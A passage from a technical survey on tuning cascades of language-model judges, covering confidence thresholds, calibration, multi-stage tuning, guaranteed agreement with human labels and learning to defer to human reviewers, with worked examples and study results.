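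Bouchard confirmed the effect with simulated confidence scores on five benchmarks of questions, mathematics and code. All the scores predicted the first model's correctness with an AUROC of 0.9, but they reflected shared difficulty to different degrees. On the mathematics benchmark, the gain over random escalation fell from 3.9 points to −1.1 points as A2 rose from 0.67 to 0.93. The study's real scores predicted the first model's correctness less well, with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.80.

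*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) derives a similar two-part result but reports that the part depending on the second model is much smaller in practice, so the first model's confidence is a strong indicator by itself. Whether this holds depends on the pair of models.

An operator could also train a score to predict the gain directly. Bouchard compared two learned scores, both based on a numerical summary of the question and the answer. One predicts whether the first model is right, and the other predicts how much the second model would improve on it. The table gives the accuracy gain, in percentage points, of a two-model cascade over the best single model at the same budget. The plain scores use only the probabilities the first model assigned to the words it wrote.

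| Benchmark | Best of five plain scores | Trained on correctness | Trained on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 3.93 | 2.33 | 2.30 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 6.50 | 5.27 | 7.20 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 2.81 | 2.13 | 3.46 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 8.22 | 6.18 | 7.60 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 7.09 | 4.65 | 7.32 |

Training on the gain beat training on correctness on four of the five benchmarks, as the theory predicts. Plain confidence is a hard baseline to beat, though. Training on the gain did better than the best plain score on three benchmarks and worse on two. This comparison slightly favors plain confidence, since an operator would not know in advance which of the five plain scores was best.

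A cascade can beat random escalation and still be no more accurate than its first model alone. In *System Switch* (2026), a fast decision model answers 600 command questions from games and passes the answers it is least confident in to a slower reasoning model, which alone gets 69% of the 600 right. When the decision model had been trained on the task and was more accurate than the reasoning model, escalating by confidence beat escalating at random but never beat using the decision model alone. An accurate model's confidence can also be uninformative. For the two most accurate decision models not trained on the task, escalating by confidence was no better than escalating at random.

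A second judge that is less accurate overall can still help if it is more accurate on the cases the first judge is unsure about. The cascade in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) starts with its most accurate judge and passes cases to less accurate ones. The effect varied by type of hallucination (false or unsupported content in a reply), in a way that could not have been predicted from each judge's overall accuracy. For three types, accuracy peaked when the first judge passed on 20–30% of cases. For another, every escalation rate tested made the results worse.

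### Ranking and calibration

If an operator escalates the least confident 20% of cases, the judge's confidence scores only need to rank cases well. A threshold calculated from costs also requires the scores to be calibrated, and the 0.88 threshold came from treating p1 as a true probability. Suppose a judge is right on only 80% of the verdicts it gives a confidence of 0.9. The operator accepts these verdicts because 0.9 is above the threshold, at an expected cost of 2 cents each, when a perfect fallback judge would have cost 1.2 cents. With enough labelled cases, the operator can find the stated confidence at which the judge is right 88% of the time and set the threshold there.

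One threshold cannot correct every kind of miscalibration. Suppose that at a stated confidence of 0.9, a judge's passes are right 95% of the time and its fails 80% of the time. If each error costs 10 cents, the passes should stand and the fails should escalate, so each verdict needs its own threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Charalampakos and colleagues also arrive at one threshold per class for classification tasks.

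Improving calibration can leave ranking unchanged or make it worse. Temperature scaling, a common correction, uses a single factor to make all of a judge's probabilities more or less extreme. On a yes/no question this never changes the order of the cases, so a gate that escalates the bottom 20% would still escalate the same cases. When Li and colleagues fitted this correction to Jev on small samples, it improved the probabilities on one benchmark and worsened them on two.

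In another test, Li and colleagues had Jev choose the best of four replies to each of 100 prompts, with the replies shown in four different orders. Averaging the probabilities over the four orders made Jev's confidence better at separating correct choices from incorrect ones, raising the AUROC from 0.815 to 0.854, but it also more than doubled the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, from 0.046 to 0.106. Averaging would therefore help a gate, but a threshold calculated from costs would need adjusting.

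### The Jev study

Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University provide the most direct evidence on whether a cheap judge's confidence can be used to decide which cases to pass on. In September 2026 they compared the judge Jev with fourteen large language models and two reward models (models that score or rank replies without explaining why). Each language model received the same material as Jev and had to return a verdict with probabilities and no explanation.

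Most of the cases came from three public benchmarks. RewardBench supplied 1,500 pairs of replies that test ordinary preferences in chat, safety and reasoning. JudgeBench supplied 350 harder pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. HaluEval supplied 3,000 answers, and the judge had to decide whether the given evidence supported each one. The study also included 150 final answers to check against a reference and 172 easy control cases.

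Because benchmark labels contain mistakes, the researchers checked some of them by hand. From a subset of 990 cases, they took all 163 on which Jev or GPT-6 Astra disagreed with the label, and added 20 controls. A team member judged these cases without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts. On JudgeBench, the reviewer agreed with GPT-6 Astra on 57 of the 69 cases where the two judges differed, and with Jev on one. On HaluEval, both judges had been marked wrong on 26 of the reviewed cases, but the evidence did not support the label in 24 of them. The check is limited because the reviewers belonged to the research team and looked at few cases where both judges had agreed with the label.

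The main result compares the two judges at different levels of Jev's confidence, in rows that overlap. It uses the original labels of the three benchmarks. For preference pairs, confidence is the average over both orders of the replies.

| Jev's confidence | Cases | Jev right | GPT-6 Astra right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,332 | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| 0.9 or higher | 3,744 | 94.7% | 94.4% |
| Below 0.9 | 1,106 | 67.7% | 75.0% |
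| Below 0.6 | 214 | 55.1% | 69.6% |

GPT-6 Astra did better than Jev only on cases where Jev was unsure. Paying for it on the other cases would not have improved the results, so a gate can use Jev's confidence to decide which cases to pass on. Jev still makes some confident errors, which a later section covers.

GPT-6 Astra also did much worse on the cases that Jev doubted. Jev's accuracy was 27 points lower on the doubtful cases than on the confident ones, and GPT-6 Astra's was 19 points lower. The second judge's error rate is therefore far from constant, contrary to the assumption in the proof by Charalampakos and colleagues. Shared difficulty also cancels about 70% of the gain here, whereas *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* describes it as a small correction. Escalating the 1,106 doubtful cases raises overall accuracy by about 1.3 points more than escalating the same number at random.

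Escalating a case can correct an error or introduce one. Of the 214 least confident cases, Jev got 96 wrong, and GPT-6 Astra got 63 of those right. We can infer from the percentages that GPT-6 Astra also got about 32 cases wrong that Jev had right. The net improvement is therefore about 31 cases, roughly half the number of errors corrected.

Each GPT-6 Astra judgment cost about 1.2 cents. On cases with a confidence below 0.9, GPT-6 Astra was 7.3 points more accurate than Jev. If an error costs 10 cents, escalating these cases gains an average of 0.73 cents per case, which is less than the judgment costs, so the expected-gain rule is against escalating the whole group. Escalating only the cases below 0.6 is worthwhile, because the average gain is about 1.45 cents. Chow's rule would have escalated every case below 0.9, because Jev's errors on them cost an average of 3.2 cents per case, and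 the rule counts all of that as saved, as if the fallback judge corrected every error. Escalating the whole group would be worthwhile only if an error cost more than about 16 cents.

The true gain is probably somewhat larger than measured. Nearly half of the doubtful cases come from HaluEval, where many labels are wrong, and a judge that gives the correct verdict on a mislabelled case is counted as wrong. On all three benchmarks, the human check favoured GPT-6 Astra more than the original labels did.

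How well Jev's confidence ranks its verdicts depends on the task. As mentioned earlier, the AUROC was 0.88 on RewardBench and 0.73 on JudgeBench. It was 0.83 on HaluEval, but only 0.57 on pairs that test explicit formatting instructions. On open-ended replies with no reference to check against, it was 0.50, which is no better than chance.

Escalation can be worth more on a benchmark where AUROC is lower. On RewardBench, where AUROC was highest, Jev and GPT-6 Astra were each right on 92.5% of pairs. On JudgeBench, AUROC was lower, but GPT-6 Astra was right on 93.1% of pairs and Jev on 78.6%, and GPT-6 Astra corrected 60 of Jev's 75 errors. A cascade can therefore improve accuracy more on JudgeBench, but it has to escalate many more cases to do so.

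### Verdicts to read and verdicts to derive

Jev did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on the benchmarks where the verdict is evident from reading the text, and did worse on those where it had to work the verdict out. A judge can see whether a reply refuses a harmful request, or whether a passage of evidence supports an answer, by reading it. But a judge has to trace what a program does to tell whether it gives the right output.

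Li and colleagues grouped the cases by skill and found that Jev and GPT-6 Astra were within about two points of each other on chat quality, refusals, requests that deserve an answer, and factual support. Jev trailed by 7.0 points on expert knowledge, 12.9 on code, 14.3 on mathematics and 27.6 on logic puzzles, where it was right on 68.4% of cases and GPT-6 Astra on 95.9%.

Whether a case should be passed on depends less on its subject than on the work needed to judge it. Both judges were right at least 99% of the time on pairs of programs in which one contains a visible bug, but Jev trailed the other judge by 21.4 points on competition-style programs that a judge has to trace through to tell whether they are correct.

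A plausible explanation is that Jev writes no text and so cannot work through a problem in steps. GPT-4.1, a language model that also answered without reasoning first, was right on only 71.7% of JudgeBench pairs. But reasoning does not guarantee a good result. Qwen3.8 27B did some reasoning and was right on 74.3%. TypeSafe has not published how Jev works, so Li and colleagues could not establish the cause of the pattern they measured.

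Difficulty has a similar effect. The researchers measured it by counting how many of the 13 other language models got a case wrong. On the 3,286 cases that all 13 got right, Jev and GPT-6 Astra were both nearly perfect. On the 311 cases that at least ten got wrong, both were right only 9.6% of the time, and many of those labels are questionable. Jev trailed GPT-6 Astra only on the cases in between, by as much as 15.3 points where six to nine of the models were wrong.

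Escalation is expected to help most on moderately hard cases and very little on very easy or very hard ones. A confidence threshold can keep easy cases from being escalated, but it also passes on cases that neither judge can settle.

Before any judge runs, an operator can tell from a criterion whether the judge will only have to read the reply or will also have to work out an answer. This is easier than predicting how difficult a case will be. A criterion such as "the final answer is correct" could therefore have a stricter threshold for accepting the cheap judge's verdict than "the reply recommends seeing a doctor", or go straight to the strong judge.

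## Setting thresholds across several stages

In a cascade with three or more stages, the value of passing a case on depends on what every later stage will do with it. Each threshold also determines which cases the next stage sees. An operator who tunes each stage separately on the full set of cases will therefore get thresholds that work poorly together.

In the Jev study, GPT-6 Astra was least accurate on the cases that Jev doubted most. A lower first threshold therefore leaves the fallback judge with a harder set of cases. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) calls this effect adverse selection.

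Adverse selection can also make a well-calibrated judge overconfident. Suppose a strong judge assigns a confidence of 0.85 to 100 cases and is right on 85 of them. The first judge has high confidence on 50 of these cases, and the strong judge is right on 46 of those. In the cascade, the strong judge receives only the other 50 and is right on 39, or 78%. An operator who tested the strong judge on its own would expect an error rate of 15% at this confidence but get 22%. Whenever an earlier threshold changes, the operator should therefore reset the later ones using the cases that now reach those stages.

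### Working backwards from the last stage

Backward induction solves the last decision first and uses the result to solve the one before it. Suppose an error costs 10 units, and a human review costs 1 unit and is wrong 5% of the time. Sending a case to human review then costs 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5 units on average. Accepting the strong judge's verdict at confidence p2 costs 10(1 − p2) on average, which is below 1.5 when p2 is above 0.85. The cascade should therefore accept the strong judge's verdict when p2 is at least 0.85 and send other cases to human review.

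The first judge's threshold depends on the average cost of a case that it passes on. Suppose a call to the strong judge costs 0.05. Of the cases it receives, the strong judge keeps 60%, with an error rate of 6%, and sends 40% to people:

cost of passing on = 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.06 × 10 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.01

Accepting the first judge's verdict costs 10(1 − p1), which is below 1.01 when p1 is above 0.899, so the first threshold is about 0.90.

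Now suppose the operator removes the human stage. The strong judge has to settle the remaining 40% as well, and gets 30% of them wrong:

cost of passing on = 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.06 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 10 = 1.61

The first threshold falls to about 0.84. Neither judge has changed, but the first should decide more cases itself because escalating them is now less worthwhile. Limits on reviewers' time would also lower the thresholds, since they have the same effect as a higher price for each review.

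Li and colleagues saw a similar effect when they paired Jev with different fallback judges. They used the same 96 labelled pairs and the same rule each time, and got thresholds between 0.5 and 0.9, depending only on the fallback. For five fallbacks that were no more accurate than Jev on those pairs, the threshold was 0.5, so Jev never escalated.

The calculation above uses 1.01, an average over all the cases that reach the strong judge, but changing the threshold affects only borderline cases, which are easier than that average. The next table splits the cases by the first judge's confidence, again with invented numbers.

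| First judge's confidence | Share the strong judge keeps | Its error rate on those | Cost of passing on | Cost of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 40% | 10% | 1.35 | 4.00 |
| 0.80 | 60% | 6% | 1.01 | 2.00 |
| 0.90 | 80% | 4% | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 85% | 3% | 0.53 | 0.50 |

If the strong judge receives equal numbers of cases from the first three rows, it keeps 60% of them with an error rate of 6%, as assumed above. The average cost of passing a case on is then 1.01, so the operator accepts the cases at 0.90, at a cost of 1.00 each, although passing them on would cost only 0.67. If the operator recalculates after that change, the average for the remaining two groups is 1.18 and the threshold drops further, to 0.88. Comparing the two costs row by row correctly shows that the cases at 0.90 should be passed on and those at 0.95 accepted. This comparison is the expected-gain rule of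 the previous section with the cost of all later stages included. It needs enough labelled cases at each level of confidence to estimate those costs.

### Searching for all the thresholds at once

Another approach is to try many combinations of thresholds on labelled cases and keep the best one. In a grid search, the operator picks a list of values for each threshold and replays the cascade for every combination. The replays take little extra work, because each judge judges each labelled case only once.

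The number of threshold combinations grows quickly with the number of models. A cascade of k models has k − 1 thresholds. With 20 values for each threshold, there are 20 combinations for two models, 400 for three and 160,000 for five. A larger search also needs more labels. With only 100 labelled cases, the best of 160,000 combinations may score highest by chance.

Zellinger and Thomson replace the grid with a statistical model of the judges' confidences. They calibrate each language model's confidence and then describe how these confidences vary from case to case. The statistical model has to allow for many identical values. GPT-4o mini, for example, returned a confidence of exactly 1 on 45.7% of the questions in one benchmark.

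The next step is to model how the confidences of neighbouring models depend on one another. For this they use a copula, a function that describes how two quantities vary together, whatever the distribution of each one. Theirs has a single parameter, θ, which they calculate from Kendall's τ. To find τ, take every pair of cases and subtract the share that the two models rank in opposite order from the share that they rank in the same order. The formulas are

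θ = 1/(1 − τ)

C(u, v) = exp(−[(−ln u)^θ + (−ln v)^θ]^(1/θ))

Here C(u, v) is the probability that a case's confidence is in the lowest fraction u for the first model and in the lowest fraction v for the second.

For example, suppose each of two models would pass on the 30% of all cases where it is least confident. If their confidences were independent, 9% of cases would get past both models. If τ is 0.5, then θ is 2 and the formula gives 18%. The second model then passes on 61% of the cases it receives, compared with 30% if it received every case. If the next stage is human review, an operator who assumed independence would plan for half as many reviews as needed.

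For longer cascades, Zellinger and Thomson assume that each model's confidence depends only on that of the model just before it. They can then write the error rate and the cost as smooth functions of all the thresholds, and have a standard optimiser minimise

error rate + λ × expected cost

The weight λ is how much the operator cares about cost relative to errors. In the example above, where one error counts as much as 10 units of cost, λ is 0.1. Repeating the search with different weights gives the lowest error rate for each level of cost.

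In tests on six benchmarks, this method gave cascades of three or more models a better trade-off between errors and cost than Bayesian optimisation, a search that uses the results so far to choose the next thresholds to try. The improvement averaged 4.3% and rose to 10.2% with 30 or fewer training examples, where the method's built-in assumption about how the judges are related can make up for missing data. The gain over a fine grid search was only 2.0%, so for a cascade of three models the main benefit is needing fewer labels.

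The method makes two assumptions that may not hold in judge cascades. The first is that a given confidence means the same accuracy for every case that reaches a model. The copula accounts for the second model's lower confidence on difficult cases, but not for its lower accuracy at the same confidence, as in the example where a confidence of 0.85 meant 78% accuracy. The second is that the length of a case is unrelated to confidence, although hard cases are often longer.

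### Sending a case straight to people

A case that leaves the cheap judge very unsure often leaves the strong judge unsure too, and the call to the strong judge is then wasted. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025) therefore gives each model a second, lower confidence threshold. A model answers when its confidence is above the upper threshold, passes the case on when it is between the two, and abstains when it is below the lower one. In a judge cascade with a human stage, abstaining early would mean sending the case straight to human reviewers.

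They illustrate the saving with a large model that abstains on 30% of all queries. Suppose smaller models abstain early on a fifth of these queries, and four out of five of their early abstentions are correct. The smaller models then abstain on 7.5% of all queries, including 1.5% that the large model would have answered. If an early abstention costs a tenth of the full price, the total cost falls by 6.75% and the share of unanswered queries rises from 30% to 31.5%.

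The extra thresholds make tuning harder. A cascade of k models now has 2k − 1 thresholds instead of k − 1, because every model, including the last, can abstain. For three models, that means five thresholds instead of two. With 20 values for each threshold, a grid search would have up to 3.2 million combinations instead of 400. Zellinger and colleagues used the copula method rather than a grid search.

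They tested early abstention on six benchmarks, including mathematics, medical questions and summaries, and compared it with cascades where only the last model could abstain. On average, early abstention cut costs by 13.0% and errors by 5.0%, and raised the abstention rate by 4.1%. A combined measure of errors, cost and abstentions improved by 2.2% on average, ranging from 2% worse to 7.3% better across benchmarks. The largest gains came from pairs with a very expensive second model. When the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 followed the 1-billion version, the combined measure improved by 24% on summaries and 12% on mathematics. For one pair of similar-sized models, the measure was 12% worse on mathematics.

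Early abstention helped most when cost mattered a lot and abstaining carried little penalty. In a judge cascade, the penalty is usually high because a human review costs more than a model call. In the worked example, skipping the strong judge saves 0.05 per case, but each case it would have settled, at an expected cost of 0.6, goes to people at a cost of 1.5. Skipping it is worthwhile only if it would have settled fewer than about one in 18 of the skipped cases. If a call to the strong judge cost 0.5 instead, the limit would be ten in 18, and early abstention would be useful much more often.

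### Guaranteeing a level of agreement

The methods so far require the operator to put a price on errors. Jung and colleagues let the operator choose a target instead, such as 90% agreement with people on the cases that the cascade settles. The operator also sets an allowed chance of failure, such as 10%. Their method, Cascaded Selective Evaluation, works as follows for a single judge:

1. Collect a calibration set of cases with human labels and run the judge on all of them. Most of the paper's experiments use 500 cases.
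2. Start with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999. Count the cases that the judge would keep, and how often it disagrees with the human label on them.
3. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the true disagreement rate. With a 10% chance of failure, this is the highest rate at which the judge would still have a 10% chance of producing so few disagreements.
4. If the bound is no higher than the target allows, loosen the threshold slightly and repeat. At the first failure, stop and use the last threshold that passed.

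The table shows three invented steps for a target of 90% agreement.

| Threshold | Cases kept | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 5 | 5.0% | 9.1% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 150 | 9 | 6.0% | 9.3% | Pass |
| 0.85 | 200 | 16 | 8.0% | 11.0% | Stop |

The procedure chooses 0.90. An operator who looked only at the observed rate would have accepted 0.85 and continued to even looser thresholds.

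Testing many thresholds normally raises the risk that a bad one passes by luck. Testing them from strictest to most lax and stopping at the first failure avoids this. The procedure can end on a bad threshold only if the first bad one tested passes, which has at most a 10% chance of happening.

For a cascade, Jung and colleagues calibrate the judges in order and divide the allowed chance of failure equally among them. With three judges and a total of 10%, each judge gets 3.3%. They set the first judge's threshold using the whole calibration set, remove the cases that this judge would keep, and calibrate the second judge on the rest. They then repeat the process for the third. The chance that any of the three guarantees fails is at most 10%. If all three hold, the whole cascade meets the target, because its disagreement rate is a weighted average of the three judges' rates.

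Dividing the allowance makes each test stricter. At 3.3%, neither 0.95 nor 0.90 would pass in the table above, so the operator would need more labels or a stricter threshold.

Unlike backward induction, this procedure starts with the first judge and works forwards. It deals with adverse selection by calibrating each judge only on the cases that reach it. But it doesn't account for the cost or quality of later stages, so it isn't designed to find the cheapest cascade that meets the target. It is also stricter than the target requires, because each judge has to reach 90% agreement separately. Under the overall target alone, a first judge with 95% agreement could make up for a second judge with 85%.

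Jung and colleagues tested the method on TL;DR, a set of paired summaries of online posts, with a target of 90% agreement. Their cascade ran from the small open model Mistral-7B through GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. They repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data into calibration and test cases, and counted how often agreement on the settled test cases reached the target.

| Method | Cases settled | Target met |
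|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on every case | 100% | 0% of runs |
| GPT-4, threshold 0.9 on its raw confidence | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Cascade, threshold 0.9 on raw confidence | 64.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4, threshold from the observed rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Calibrated cascade | 55.7% | 90.8% |

Adding cheaper judges made raw confidence less reliable. With a threshold of 0.9, GPT-4 alone met the target in 42.0% of runs, but the cascade never met it because the weaker judges were overconfident and decided most of its cases. A threshold set from the observed rate failed in about half of runs, as expected of a rule that aims exactly at the target. The calibrated cascade decided only slightly fewer cases than that rule and met the target in 90.8% of runs, close to the guaranteed 90%.

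To keep the guarantee, the cascade leaves 44.3% of the cases undecided. Human reviewers who receive these cases will find them harder than average. On a set of chatbot conversations, 81.5% of human annotators agreed with the majority on the cases that the cascade left undecided, compared with 90.2% on those it settled. The human error rate in a backward calculation should therefore also be measured on the cases that reach the human stage.

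The results also depend on how Jung and colleagues measure confidence. In a method they call "simulated annotators", they run each judge five times per case, each time with five example verdicts from a different human annotator, and average the probabilities. On a set of chatbot replies, this raised Mistral-7B's AUROC from 0.46, slightly worse than chance, to 0.63. The guarantee holds with other measures, but one that ranks verdicts badly will leave more cases undecided.

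Operators often calibrate a cascade on replies from known models, then use it to judge replies from new ones. Jung and colleagues tested this by using different chatbots for the calibration and test cases. The cascade still met its 85% target in 91.0% of runs, but coverage fell from 63.2% to 55.4%. The proof doesn't cover such changes, so this result is weak evidence of how the cascade would handle larger ones, such as a new task.

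### Where the guarantee has fallen short

Two papers from 2026 report that the method often misses its promised success rate. Both attribute this to the order of the confidences. Jung and colleagues expect agreement with people to fall as the threshold falls, but it doesn't always.

The first problem arises when a judge has to pick the best of many replies. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* that the judge divides its probability among all the candidates, so even the best reply may get a small share. They measured how often a stricter threshold gave lower agreement than a laxer one. For the open model Qwen2.5-72B on TL;DR, this happened in 14% of comparisons with five candidates and 34% with 20. A random order would give about 50%. The share of runs that met the target fell from 82% to 50%, well below the promised 90%.

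The order of the confidences may not fully explain the shortfall. Stopping at the first failure guards against bad thresholds whatever the order, so a disordered confidence should mainly make the procedure stop too early and settle fewer cases. The researchers split each dataset into calibration and test halves, so chance affects both equally, which may explain some of the shortfall. By a rough calculation, a threshold that only just passes calibration would meet the target in about 82% of test halves. That matches the result with five candidates, but the fall to 50% is too large to explain this way.

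Their remedy first reduces the candidates to a shortlist. To set its length, they look up where the judge ranked the reply that people preferred in each calibration case, and choose a length that includes that reply at least 90% of the time. If the preferred reply is in the top three in 905 of 1,000 cases, a shortlist of three is long enough. They then measure the judge's confidence as the margin between its chosen reply and the next best one on the shortlist, and use the strict-to-lax procedure to set a threshold on that margin. With a target of 90% for each step, the combined target is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. The combined guarantee also assumes that the shortlist is at least as reliable on high-margin cases as on others, which they checked only by experiment.

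With ten candidates, five cascades with ordinary thresholds met the 81% target in 64% to 68% of runs and settled 57% to 63% of cases. The two-step versions met the target in 91% to 94% of runs and settled 74% to 81% of cases.

The size of this improvement is uncertain because some figures are hard to reconcile. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people on 52% of the TL;DR cases when it decided all of them. With the two-step method, it decided 64% of the cases with 88% agreement, which means it agreed with people on 56% of all cases. A method that only filters a judge's choices can't increase the number that agree with people, so either the second step also changes some choices or the two agreement figures are not comparable.

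The guarantee can also fall short when there are only two replies. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, trained a small neural network to produce a better confidence score. Its inputs are the judge's probabilities from prompts with different sets of example verdicts. It trains on pairs of cases, one where the judge agreed with people and one where it didn't, and learns to score the first higher than the second by at least a given margin. A wide margin separates the cases more clearly but is harder to achieve on noisy data, so the training procedure adjusts the margin as it goes.

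The table shows the percentage of runs in which each of two cascades met a target of 85% agreement. Both cascades end with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. The procedure's stated guarantee is at least 90% in every column.

| Cascade | Confidence | AlpacaEval | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-OSS-120B | Simulated annotators | 90.8 | 46.9 | 90.2 | 73.6 |
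| Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-OSS-120B | Learned | 94.8 | 51.6 | 92.7 | 79.2 |
| Mistral-7B, Llama3-70B, GPT-OSS-120B | Simulated annotators | 72.8 | 37.0 | 74.0 | 59.0 |
| Mistral-7B, Llama3-70B, GPT-OSS-120B | Learned | 82.1 | 42.8 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

The learned score raised the success rate in all eight comparisons. But the original method had reached 90% in only two of them, and the learned score didn't bring any of the other six up to 90%. An operator who needs the guarantee should therefore test it on separate labelled cases before relying on it.

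The learned score is also expensive. Jin and colleagues used about 3,000 training examples for each dataset, six times the 500 cases used for calibration. Their definition requires one run of the judge for every possible subset of each annotator's examples, which comes to 155 runs per case with five annotators and five examples each. Those runs would cancel much of the savings from using a cheap judge.

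### How many labels a threshold needs

Li and colleagues, in the Jev study, measured how the number of labels affects a single threshold. Their target is relative to the fallback judge: the cascade may be at most two percentage points less accurate than the fallback would be on every case. For each labelled case, let d be 1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only the fallback is right, and 0 otherwise. They compared two rules, and each one picks the lowest threshold that meets its condition:

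point rule: average of d ≥ −0.02

lower-bound rule: average of d − 1.645·s/√n ≥ −0.02

Here s is the standard deviation of d and n is the number of labelled cases. The second rule uses a pessimistic estimate of the average, and the true average should fall below this estimate only about 5% of the time.

On one set of 100 labelled pairs, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly two points, the most the point rule allows. Its lower bound was a loss of 4.3 points, so the lower-bound rule rejected it and chose 0.95. With 100 labels, the lower-bound rule rejects a threshold even if the cascade loses only one case to the fallback and wins none. A true loss of one point would usually be acceptable, but it takes about 270 labels to show that it is within the two-point limit.

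To compare the rules, Li and colleagues used the 1,850 preference pairs from RewardBench and JudgeBench, with GPT-6 Astra as the fallback. They drew a small sample, chose a threshold on it, and measured the cascade on the remaining pairs. Across 2,000 draws, the point rule lost more than two points in 40–50% of cases, however large the sample was. More labels don't help because the rule picks the lowest threshold that seems acceptable, which uses up the whole tolerance. With a more precise estimate, the loss is closer to the limit but still exceeds it about as often.

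The lower-bound rule reduced these failures to about 5% with 96 labels. Separate thresholds for RewardBench and JudgeBench reduced them to 0.6% with 96 labels and 0.1% with 192. Separate thresholds help because the two benchmarks need very different ones. Jev could stay within half a point of GPT-6 Astra without escalating any RewardBench pairs, but on JudgeBench it needed a threshold of 0.99, which escalates 90% of the pairs. About four-fifths of all the pairs come from RewardBench, so a shared threshold tends to be too low for JudgeBench. These failure rates are probably lower than they would be in real use, because the labelled pairs and the test pairs came from the same pool.

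A threshold shared across benchmarks can reduce accuracy on one of them. Li and colleagues applied the point rule to 96 pairs, 64 from RewardBench and 32 from JudgeBench, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the fallback. This gave a threshold of 0.7. On new RewardBench pairs, the cascade was 0.8 points more accurate than the fallback alone, but on new JudgeBench pairs it was 4.8 points less accurate because it escalated only 28.5% of them. With only 32 JudgeBench pairs in the original sample, each pair changed measured accuracy by 3.1 points, so the sample was too small to check a two-point tolerance on that benchmark.

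Li and colleagues then tested the lower-bound rule on two new sets of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. They chose these sets because Jev was weak on them, and used 100 labels from each set to choose its threshold. The rule gave thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99. On the remaining 570 pairs, the cascade exactly matched the accuracy of GPT-6 Astra alone on both sets (88.2% and 94.7%), but it escalated 74% of the pairs, so it saved only about a quarter of the fee. A threshold of 0.9 on both sets would have escalated 60% of the pairs and lowered accuracy by half a percentage point.

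All of these tests used one threshold between two judges. In a longer cascade, setting each later threshold requires labelled cases that the earlier stages escalate, and a random sample contains few of them. It is cheaper to run the first judge on unlabelled cases and have people label only those it escalates.

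## Training a model and its handover to humans together

Learning to defer trains the cheap model and its deferral rule as one system, whereas the methods so far adjust only the thresholds. It uses records of what a human expert decided on past cases. Training can then focus the model on the cases that the expert tends to get wrong. The method comes from research on classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed set, as a pass/fail judge does.

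*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the idea as an extension of the reject option. It replaced Chow's fixed penalty for a rejection with the next decision-maker's actual error. In the paper's example, a model is often wrong about melanomas without pigment. It would normally pass these to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should classify them itself.

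### The loss and the best rule

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. The system has two parts, a classifier h that returns a verdict on case x, and a rejector r that decides whether to keep the case (0) or defer it to the human (1). If y is the correct label and m is the human's verdict, the loss on one case is

if r(x) = 0: loss = 1[h(x) ≠ y]

if r(x) = 1: loss = 1[m ≠ y] + c

The bracket 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The fee c is the price of a review divided by the cost of an error, so it is 0.1 if a review costs 1 unit and an error costs 10. The average loss over many cases is the whole system's error rate plus its spending on reviews.

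Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, work out the best possible behaviour under this loss. The classifier should return the most probable label, and the rejector should defer when

P(human is right on x) − c > P(model is right on x)

This is the expected-gain rule with a person as the second judge, and the system learns from past verdicts how likely that person is to be right. The person may also have information that the model lacks, such as a patient's history, and can then be more accurate than even a perfect model of the data.

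### A judge that specialises

Suppose a small judge and one human reviewer, a doctor, grade 500 replies that give medical advice and 500 that contain code. The doctor is right on 96% of the medical replies and 60% of the code. The judge is too small to learn both kinds well. If it is trained on everything, it is right on 76% of each kind. If it is trained mostly on code, it is right on 90% of the code and 56% of the medical replies. The fee is 0.05.

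| Arrangement | Reviews | Medical right | Code right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge trained on everything, no reviewer | 0 | 380 | 380 | 760 |
| Same judge with a confidence threshold | 500 | 430 | 340 | 770 |
| Same judge with a learned deferral rule | 500 | 480 | 380 | 860 |
| Judge and rule trained together | 500 | 480 | 450 | 930 |

The second row assumes that the judge is equally confident on both kinds of reply, and no more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. The threshold therefore sends the doctor 250 replies of each kind, even though the judge would have graded the code better. More informative confidence would improve this row, but also the two below it, because a learned rule can use confidence too.

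The learned rule defers all the medical replies to the doctor, whose accuracy of 0.96, less the fee, is well above the judge's 0.76, and leaves all the code to the judge. Joint training adds another 70 correct verdicts because the judge no longer uses its limited capacity on medical replies it will never decide. No threshold set after training can recover those 70, because they depend on what the judge learned. The specialised judge alone would get only 730 cases right, so an operator who chose between the two judges by their accuracy on all cases would pick the wrong one.

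### A loss that training can minimise

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. At each step, the training program calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect the loss, then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers it. An error count gives no such direction, because a tiny change in a parameter usually leaves every verdict the same, and the count jumps by one when a verdict does flip.

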